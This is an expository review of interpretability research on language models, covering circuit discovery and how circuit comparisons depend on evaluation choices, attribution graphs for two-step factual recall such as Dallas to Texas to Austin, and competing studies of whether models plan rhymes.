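These results depend on what counts as part of the circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 50 later components, and ACDC keeps only one of the 50 edges. In an edge-level evaluation, that edge carries the normal value and the other 49 carry values from the corrupted run. In a source-level evaluation, the head belongs to the circuit, so all 50 edges carry normal values.

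In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core's accuracy is 0.12 when only its own edges carry normal values. It rises by 85 percentage points, to about 0.97, when all outgoing edges of its components carry them. In the smallest model, the strict core gains 22 points. The strict core has the most room to improve. A full circuit with an accuracy of 0.88, for example, could gain at most 12 points.

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate whole components. This can support the claim that certain heads matter, but not that the selected connections between them are sufficient. It also makes phantom specialization hard to detect, because it restores many of the edges that differ between two circuits.

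### A task with two rules

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would detect a difference if it existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. With one cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. With the other, it must ignore the earlier text and answer from a fixed table memorized in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

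Seven of the ten models learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, the researchers checked that the rules used different components. In six models, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the memorized answers, and removing the feed-forward blocks did the reverse. The usual procedure then gave a very different picture from the one for word frequency:

| Comparison | Structural similarity | Accuracy on the other prompts |
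|---|---|---|
| Two circuits for the same rule | 0.789 | nearly 1 |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | 0.577 |

The score only compares the two rules' answers, so 0.577 is close to chance. The edges outside the shared core did not help on the other rule.

This makes it unlikely that the procedure passes every circuit. But the models were tiny, and copying with attention is about as different as possible from recalling a table with feed-forward blocks. The control does not establish that the procedure would detect two similar mechanisms competing in a large pretrained model.

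The study could not detect two kinds of specialization. ACDC makes one decision about each edge for all token positions, so it would miss rare and common words using the same edge at different positions. It also treats each component as a unit, so it would miss different features inside the same head or feed-forward block. All the pretrained models belong to one family, and the largest has 1.4 billion parameters.

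### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

ACDC finds different circuits by accident, but Chen and colleagues searched for them deliberately by adding a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit picked the right name 100% of the time.

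Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that several circuits can pass the test. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. If the two circuits were independent, the remaining one should have kept working. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both, or the rest of the model may interfere when it is no longer set to zero.

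Their smallest circuit has only three edges and still picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The edges connect the input to the first feed-forward block, that block to head 10.7, and the head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of any name it attends to. The circuit probably works by counting names. It cuts off the information that would determine where the head attends, so the head should attend equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower the logit of "John" more. If so, the circuit gets the answer without the steps of detecting, suppressing and copying that the full model appears to use. A circuit can therefore perform a task well without describing well how the model does it.

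Different circuits for the same task may not be equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits found in GPT-2 small under different analytic choices, such as the ablation method and the size threshold. The circuits were structurally more stable than random ones of the same size, but their functional agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). The paper explicitly rejects the idea that they are one mechanism in different forms. This result differs from that of the copying study, which is a good reason to test equivalence in every case.

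### How the comparison changes the verdict

Two ways of comparing the same circuits can lead to opposite conclusions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studied a transformer that predicts the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The paper compared an ordinary version of the model with one whose training forced 75% of the weights to zero. The table gives the Jaccard similarity of the top ten items in each circuit, for proofs that both versions got right.

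| Items compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Attention heads, with ties broken by head number | 0.666 |
| Attention heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 |
| Groups of similar connections | 0.163 |

A researcher could easily mistake a similarity of 0.666, which corresponds to eight heads in common out of ten, for evidence that the two models share a circuit. Many of the 1,024 heads had the same score, and the original rule broke ties by head number in both models, so it tended to put the same heads on both lists whether or not they did the same job. For groups of connections, the similarity was 0.163 and a random baseline gave 0.155, so that result isn't evidence of a shared circuit either.

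The pruning threshold can also reverse a result. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the relative size of their circuits, and the ranking changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. A claim that one kind of training leads to more compact circuits could therefore hold only at some thresholds. Functional results may be less sensitive to the threshold. In the copying study, moving to a neighbouring threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two or three, but changed the share of the benefit that carried over to other bands by at most 5.5 percentage points.

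Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the type of circuit, the threshold, the tie-breaking rule, the random baseline and the level of comparison. They also give an example of a structural difference that does matter. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in those for the individual rules. In the sparse model, removing these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%.

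### One prompt, and the prompt families again

A circuit that passes a test may be one of many that would, and using a single prompt makes this problem worse. For example, on the prompt "A B C D ... A B C", a circuit that always raises the logit of D passes even if it doesn't use the earlier text. The circuits in the copying study at least had to work on 225 new prompts with different words.

If a second prompt gives a different circuit, a researcher first needs to measure how much the circuit varies when only irrelevant details change, such as the order in which the algorithm visits the heads. The researcher then runs each circuit on the other prompt, keeping only the selected edges. A structural difference suggests a different mechanism only if it exceeds that variation and the circuits also fail on each other's prompts.

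By this standard, the prompt families that Franco and colleagues found are not yet proof of separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on prompts from another. Chen and colleagues' results do not clearly fill this gap. When they barred their search from using the three edges of their smallest circuit, they found no good circuit for both name orders together, but did find good ones for each order separately. However, when all prompts have the same name order, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could give the right answer by favouring that position, without detecting the repeated name.

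The copying study does not refute the prompt families either, because it varied word frequency, which leaves the task unchanged, while reversing the names changes the position of the right answer. Franco and colleagues' method traces what influenced attention in one run instead of pruning the whole model to a sufficient set of edges, so random variation of the kind seen with ACDC is a poor explanation for GPT-2 small's clean split by name order. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its method finds circuits that change less when the researcher draws new prompts, and the paper still concludes that different templates activate distinct circuits.

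The two studies also compare different things. Franco and colleagues found differences mainly in the signals that heads receive, while an edge-level test only checks which connections are open. An open edge carries whatever the earlier component writes, so a circuit could transfer perfectly between name orders even if its edges carried different signals. A more suitable test would remove the signal that marks "Kelly" as the second item in a pair and see whether head 9.9 still finds the name. If it does, the marking is probably redundant, and the case for two mechanisms is much weaker.

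## The prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and graphs of a single prompt

The circuits for copying and for indirect objects consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and most of the methods used to find them need hundreds of prompts. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that works on one prompt at a time and divides the feed-forward blocks into much smaller parts. Its introductory example is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes with "Austin". The model could first work out that the state is Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and then recall its capital, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes lead to the same answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

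### Replacing the feed-forward blocks

A feed-forward block contains many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate the blocks using units that are easier to interpret. They call the network a cross-layer transcoder and each unit a feature, which is different from a feature dimension of a hidden state.

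A feature reads the hidden state at one layer and becomes active only if the result exceeds a threshold. It can then contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. The imitation of the feed-forward contribution at layer ℓ is

F′(ℓ) = Σ D(k, ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

where a(k) lists the activations of the features at layer k, and D(k, ℓ) is a learned matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real blocks and penalizes it for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.

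To label a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. A feature that responds to mentions of Dallas is labeled "Dallas", and a feature in a late layer that raises the logit of "Austin" is labeled "say Austin". Such labels are easy to get wrong. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. They had thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

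### Building a graph for one prompt

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on a particular prompt. Researchers build it as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and the normalization factors at the values from this run.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder. At each layer and token, add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes.
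3. Calculate how much each input token, active feature and error node contributes to each later feature and to the logits.
4. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

With attention and normalization fixed, step 3 needs only multiplication and addition. The connection from a source s to a feature t has the strength

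a(s) · w(s, t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s, t) is a weight that includes the effect of the fixed attention. The input to t is the sum of its incoming connections. Suppose a Texas feature receives 5 from Dallas features, 2 from a feature for "state" and 1 from an error node (the numbers are invented). Its input is then 8, of which the Dallas features supply 5. The graph can trace those 5 back further, but not the 1, because nothing leads into an error node.

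Pruning accounts for indirect influence by following every path from a node to the output. The default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and reduce the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so step 5 is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

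Researchers train the transcoder once, on a large amount of text, and can then use it on any prompt. Every later step makes the graph specific to one prompt. The attention weights, normalization factors and error nodes change from prompt to prompt, and features that are inactive on the prompt don't appear. Pruning keeps only what matters for one output token. The groups also depend on the prompt, because researchers group features by the one aspect they share on that prompt. For example, a Texas feature in the Dallas graph responds to texts about law and government in Texas. The legal aspect hardly matters for finding the capital, but it could matter a great deal on another prompt.

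The corrections in step 2 make the modified model's output match the original's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism, because even a poor transcoder would produce it with large enough corrections. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a transcoder without corrections in a smaller model with 18 layers. On prompts that the model had completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the top prediction stayed the same about half the time.

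### Two steps and a shortcut

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on the Dallas prompt. Their graph contains these connections, among others:

| Group of features | What it promotes |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" features, and Austin directly |
| "capital" | "say a capital" features |
| "Texas" | "say Austin" features, and the output "Austin" directly |
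| "say a capital" | "say Austin" features, and the output "Austin" directly |
| "say Austin" | The output "Austin" |

The main path runs from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "say a capital" to Austin. Other connections run directly from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps but also uses this shortcut. They also found a feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next token. Such features are common in late layers, and the researchers suspect that the model uses them to regulate its confidence.

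In these graphs, "direct" means only that no other feature lies in between. Attention heads can still transform the information, and the graph doesn't break that transformation down into features. The direct connections are what one would expect if the model had memorized Dallas and Austin as a pair, but they don't prove that it did.

### Swapping Texas for California

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They first inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to complete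 the sentence with something other than a capital.

For a more specific test, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" builds a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph has the same structure, with California features where the first had Texas features. Inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California features in the Dallas prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger activation.

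The swap is better evidence of an intermediate step than inhibition is. Many kinds of damage could make a model lose the right answer, but the two-step account predicts the specific wrong answer "Sacramento". Later parts of the model must therefore use the state features to determine which capital to name. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, and its features could still promote Austin directly, so the route through the state had a stronger effect on the answer than the direct route at the strengths used.

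The experiment doesn't show how much each route contributes in an ordinary run. Setting the Texas features to negative values may lower the probability of "Austin" more than removing them would, so the Texas route may look more important than it normally is. Setting those features to zero and measuring how much of the probability of "Austin" remained would give a fairer estimate of the shortcut's share.

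Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is also automatic. The procedure holds the altered feed-forward outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer have to match the graph's direct connections. It also keeps the attention weights from the original run. Lindsey and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. For these reasons, they give most weight to changes in the model's output. However, they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

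Interventions on whole groups of features leave most of the individual connections untested. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated single features and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. The predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later but much worse for effects many layers later.

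### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and describe them as "existence proofs" and a biased sample. Neither the estimate nor the examples show how often the model reasons in two steps.

One cause of failure is that the transcoder misses part of what the feed-forward blocks do. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%. How much this matters depends on the prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the capitals and spelling in a request for malware, error nodes made up almost the whole graph at the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

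Fixing the attention weights causes a different problem, because the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An induction head probably finds the name, but the graph only shows that the first "Sally" made the second more likely.

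An attribution graph would probably work no better on the sentence about Mary and John, because the suppression signal in that circuit works through attention. The graph could show "Mary" contributing to the answer but omit the comparison of names that led the model to it. The method suits the Dallas prompt better, because recalling a state and its capital seems to depend less on choosing between tokens in the text.

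The features can also be too specific for comparing prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. If two prompts activate different "say during" features, their graphs have different nodes even if the mechanism is the same, so whether the graphs match depends on how a person groups the features. The same problem arose with the circuits for copying.

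### Checking the groups with other prompts

*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues have since found very similar circuitry in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also recalls the state first and then its capital. Those findings still relied on people interpreting the graphs. *ADAG* automates this work for a whole dataset of questions about capitals by sorting the features into 64 groups and generating descriptions of them.

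In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use additional prompts to decide what each feature does. They use Gemma-2-2B and a public transcoder. For each original prompt, a language model writes four or five short texts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then label each feature by where it is active in these texts, and features with the same role and name form a group. Despite its name, probe prompting does not train a classifier.

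A single prompt can mislead about what a feature does. On the Dallas prompt, one feature in layer 20 is active at "is", so it seems to detect that word. Across the other texts, it is also active at "the" and "as", and its value is highest just before "capital", so its label under the rules is "say capital".

A 2025 preprint of this work compared the features active on prompts with the same structure but different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland. Across all layers combined, about 64% of the features carried over, but the overlap was roughly 80% to 92% in early layers and 0% to 50% in late ones. This is roughly what the two-step account predicts, since "say Austin" features should not be active when the answer is Sacramento. But the prompts share most of their words, which could explain much of the early overlap, and a feature active on both prompts need not do the same job on both.

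In the 2026 version, Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by intervention. In each swap, they suppressed features for one entity, amplified those for another and checked whether the new answer appeared in the model's continuation. Unlike in the Anthropic experiments, the attention weights could change in response. As a control, they used the same number of features from the same layers, chosen at random from outside the relevant groups. The 2026 version reports 44,596 swaps, although the conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596.

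| Type of question | Entity pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Middle step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 24.1% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The results for labelled features are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the starting entity, the middle step and the answer for every pair, and searched for a better strength if the standard one failed. The random features got the same search but only three attempts per pair. In the capitals test, the best single combination at the standard strength, state and capital together, succeeded on 43.6% of pairs. The extra attempts can't account for the gap between 72.8% for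 labelled features and 0.7% for random ones, but they make the headline figure higher than any single intervention achieved.

The last column, also at the standard strength, is the most relevant to two-step reasoning because it shows the results of amplifying only the middle step, such as Texas, which requires the model to get from there to the capital. Many of the other successful combinations include features for the answer itself, and amplifying "say Austin" could produce "Austin" even in a model that never represents the state. Amplifying only the middle step worked for most book pairs and almost a quarter of capital pairs, but for only one of the 90 painting pairs. The evidence for a usable middle step is therefore good for books, moderate for capitals and close to absent for paintings.

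The criterion for success is also lenient, because the continuation only needs to contain the first token of the new answer. A swap from Seurat's *La Grande Jatte* to Monet's *Water Lilies* counted as a success, although "Claude" had a probability of only about 6% and "Georges" was still more likely.

In three of the four domains, the random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but did not steer the model towards the intended new one. A drop in the right answer after inhibition is therefore weak support for a label. This is another reason to trust the swap to Sacramento more than the inhibition of the Dallas group.

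Birardi and Paulo could compare their groups with hand-made ones only for the Dallas prompt. People had sorted 21 features into five groups, while the automatic method sorted 458 into eight. With Texas as the target, the automatic groups redirected the answer to "Austin" from 40 of the 49 other starting states, and the hand-made groups did so from 38. Random features never did, and the features with the most influence in the graph did so from 6 at most. A feature's influence on the original answer is evidently a poor guide to what the feature represents.

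Unlike a single graph, these experiments show that groups labelled from a few prompts can predict the results of thousands of swaps. They don't show how often Gemma-2-2B uses the two steps without intervention, because 72.8% is the success rate for changing the answer. They also don't measure the direct route from city to capital. Swaps into Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked, probably because the model often fails to name those capitals even without a swap.

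All four domains concern facts that require two steps, and only the names change within each domain, so the swaps don't test whether the same groups would work if the question had a different form, such as "Dallas is in a state whose capital is". Birardi and Paulo leave other models and longer reasoning to future work. In a small trial with a French prompt about opposites, their rules produced incoherent groups until they added French function words.

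## The line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the claim that models plan rhymes

On the Dallas prompt, the hidden step was the name of a state. A rhyming couplet raises a similar question about a word the model hasn't written yet. Given "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. Anthropic used the couplet in a summary of its research for general readers, and later studies of planning usually start from it.

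A model could arrive at "rabbit" in two ways. It could improvise, writing the line one token at a time and selecting a word that rhymes and fits only when it reaches the end. Or it could plan, selecting a likely ending before it starts the line, which then influences the words that come before it. As with Dallas and Austin, we can't tell from the output alone which of these happened.

### Candidate words at the line break

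Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it," although they had expected to find improvisation. Features at the token "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which in turn activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate features then promote "say rabbit" features at the last token before the rhyme.

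To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time and measured how likely a different final word became. Only the intervention at the line break had any effect.

This position test covers one poem and one kind of feature. It shows where features for whole words can change the ending, but it doesn't show that only the line break matters for the rhyme. According to the graph, the rhyme sound comes from the word "it".

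A plan should also affect the words before the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues therefore made a second graph, for the word "like", in which the "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, and the line now described the hunger as "a powerful habit". This is the best evidence for planning on the carrot couplet, because the earlier words should not have changed if the model selected its ending only at the last moment.

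The evidence from other poems is thinner. Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases (probably 35 of 50, with two injections per poem). The count may include near misses, since one of the sample successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". Many of the new lines also no longer rhyme, such as one ending in "green" after a first line ending in "light". The 70% therefore measures how often the model can write towards a word someone else chose, not how often it chooses one itself.

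Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan.

### Three claims in one result

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the position test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because neither the model nor its transcoder is public. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported replicating the test in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A correction in July limited this claim. The intervention did work at only one token, but that was the last token of the prompt, directly before the rhyme, and intervening at the line break had no effect.

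In September, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, made this difference the main subject and divided the original result into three claims:

- **Position specificity:** the intervention works at one position and nowhere else.
- **Site identity:** that position is the line break before the new line.
- **Stored plan:** features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

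Position specificity alone isn't evidence of planning. If the only effective position is right before the rhyme, the intervention may make the model more likely to output the injected word next, which would also work in a model that improvises.

Jacopin tested the claims on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, using four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. These models rarely rhyme without help, so he gave them four-line poems that stop just before the last word. In one poem, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for words ending in "-out", injected a feature for "around", and repeated this at every token of the prompt.

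In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 until he intervened at the last token, which raised it to 0.48. Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.85 on another poem. The five combinations with Qwen3 models also had a single effective position, but the probability there never rose above 0.009, which is too low to change the text noticeably. The effective position was the last prompt token in six of the seven combinations and the token before it in the other.

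For a broader test, Jacopin reanalysed 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected feature, all from the Gemma and Llama models. He counted an effect as detectable if the probability at the best position was more than ten times the typical level for that pair. The effect was detectable in 247 pairs, and in all of them the best position was the last prompt token. In 29 of the other pairs, the best position was a line break, but the probability there was never more than 2.6 times the typical level.

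Position specificity thus holds in these models, but it is less informative than it looks, because the random features Jacopin injected also had their greatest effect at the last token in most runs. The real features differed in the size of their effect. In Gemma, no random feature raised the probability of its own top word above 0.000004. The last token seems to be simply where an intervention can most directly affect the next word.

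He also looked for a stored plan by checking every active feature at the line breaks, on one prompt per combination. Features that promote rhyming words were no more common there than in the middle of a line. His earlier code had shown rhyme features active at the last prompt token, but it had read the hidden state at the wrong point in the layer. After he corrected the error, the features he had been suppressing and injecting had activations of exactly zero at that token, so "suppressing" them had removed nothing and only pushed the hidden state in the opposite direction.

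### Letting the model write the whole line

A poem that stops just before the rhyme may leave nothing to plan, so Jacopin cut the prompts at the line break, intervened there and let the models write the whole fourth line. He collected 8,640 lines from four combinations, with and without interventions.

The intervention had a strong effect, but only on the next word. In Gemma 2 2B with the smaller of its two transcoders, 703 of 720 lines opened with the injected word "around", and none did without the intervention. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends with the original poem's rhyme.

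With the intervention, the number of Gemma's lines that ended in a word rhyming with "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these lines just repeated "around" or became repetitive after starting with it. When Jacopin excluded every line containing the injected word, the count was 17 without the intervention and 0 with it. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, so it is exploratory, but the original count doesn't clearly separate steered from unsteered lines either.

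Unlike the earlier experiments, Jacopin's last test doesn't depend on having found the right features. He took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. He replaced the hidden state at the line break of one poem with that of the other, at every layer, and let Gemma 2 2B write the fourth line. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. That difference could easily be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

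The hidden states at the two line breaks differed, so the line break contains some information about the preceding word. Patching the line break also made the model open its line with the other poem's rhyme word slightly more often (33 times instead of 4). But Gemma 2 2B doesn't seem to use this information when it gets to the rhyme.

The controls in this test confirm that the patch changes nothing when it shouldn't. For instance, patching a poem with its own hidden state leaves the output unchanged. But none of the controls shows a position where patching does change the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Testing a patch at the last word of the third line would have been useful, because other studies found that most models can be redirected there.

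### Why the small models don't refute the original result

Jacopin describes his result as a boundary condition, not a refutation. In models of this size, with these transcoders, the position that determines the rhyme is next to the rhyme. He estimates that his models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their transcoders have 10 to 2,000 times fewer features. Planning could begin at some size in between.

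Jacopin also found features differently from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues started from a word the model had written and traced it back, so they could find any feature that had influenced it. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders, so he searched for features whose output promotes a rhyming word. Such features tend to mean "say this word now", and a plan might be stored in other kinds of features. Patching avoids this problem, but he could use it in only one model because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on the poems the test required.

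An earlier version of the paper concluded that the small models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin weakened this to the claim that his tests did not recover a plan, which is all that negative results can support.

The earlier paper *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tried the carrot prompt on a small model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The paper counts a feature as part of a plan for a later word if it meets two conditions. The feature's output must promote that word, and suppressing the feature early must change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the planned word, and remove the planned word from the text.

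No feature met both conditions on the carrot prompt. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, where they combined with features for its sound and for compulsion ("had to grab"). This is almost exactly the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude. Because the result comes from a single prompt, it shows only that the same line can lead to different mechanisms in different models.

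### Where larger models keep the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar patching experiment on 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. For example, they ran a model on a first line ending in "fright" and replaced a hidden state with the one from the same line ending in "fear". The patch succeeded if the model then wrote a line that rhymed with "fear". They tried this at the last word of the first line and at the line break, with five pairs of lines and 20 samples per pair. The table gives the success rate for nine of the models when Ma and Rui patched every layer at once.

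| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the line break has the effect that Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude, at least on the rhyming sound. It has almost no effect in every other model tested. The 67% result also makes Jacopin's 11 of 1,260 more convincing, because it shows that patching can detect the line break's effect when there is one.

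Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In the early layers, only patches at the last word change the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, those patches stop working and patches at the line break begin to work, with a success rate that peaks at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that move information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only the information these heads moved between those two positions changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, while doing the same with random sets of heads never changed it. These percentages are rough because there were only five pairs of lines, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs.

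The researchers also trained classifiers, another method called "probing", to predict the upcoming rhyme word from hidden states. In the largest model of each family, the classifiers did much better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. Yet patching the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had almost no effect, so these models have information about the rhyme there but don't appear to use it at that point. If Ma and Rui had relied on the classifiers alone, they could have reported that all three models plan the rhyme.

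Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a similar result by another method. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had a language model write 105 first lines for each. For two groups, they calculated a steering vector,

s = 1.5 · (average hidden state for the target rhyme − average hidden state for the original rhyme)

from 85 of the lines, and added it at a single token while the model completed the other 20. Across 23 models, adding it at the last word made most of them produce the target rhyme about as often as they normally produce the right one. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

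Maar and colleagues also blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well when one of them was blocked and failed only when both were. So the line break can supply the rhyme in this model, but it isn't necessary.

The results for Jacopin's three claims therefore differ between Gemma 3 27B and his small models. In Gemma, the line break is an effective site but not the only one, so the claim of position specificity fails. The claim about a stored plan partly holds, because the model uses rhyme information at the line break. Neither study shows that this information specifies a particular word, such as "rabbit", as it did in Claude.

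### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

If changing a hidden state changes the rhyme, that state influences the ending. But the first line already determines the rhyming sound. Replacing the hidden state of "fright" with that of "fear" is much like editing the prompt, so even a model that improvises would then end its line with a different rhyme. It is harder to establish whether the choice of ending affects the words before it.

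Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes a specific later word or concept, and in backward planning the same representation also causes the earlier words that make room for it. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines of couplets, covering 43 topics. Ameisen also worked on the original Anthropic study.

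Hanna and Ameisen found features for rhyming sounds at the end of the first line. They turned these down, turned up the features from a couplet with a different rhyme, and let the model continue. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by their definition. That rate is respectable, given that the largest model rhymed correctly in only 60% of cases without intervention.

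To look for backward planning, they removed the last word from the lines the model had written with and without steering, then had the steered model finish both. If the words in the steered line had been chosen to lead to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the unsteered one. It produced the rhyme about equally often after both. The steering had changed the words in the middle, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely.

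Attribution graphs from the larger Qwen3 models suggest why. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line cause it to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. This would also explain why most models in the patching study depend on the last word throughout. A few graphs from the 14-billion-parameter model did show what looks like planning for a phrase, though not for a whole line. They contained features for a specific word slightly ahead of time, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night".

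Maar and colleagues are more optimistic about backward planning. They gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first lines or the last words, and had it supply new last words. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than by chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. Lines written under steering gave similar results for the target rhyme.

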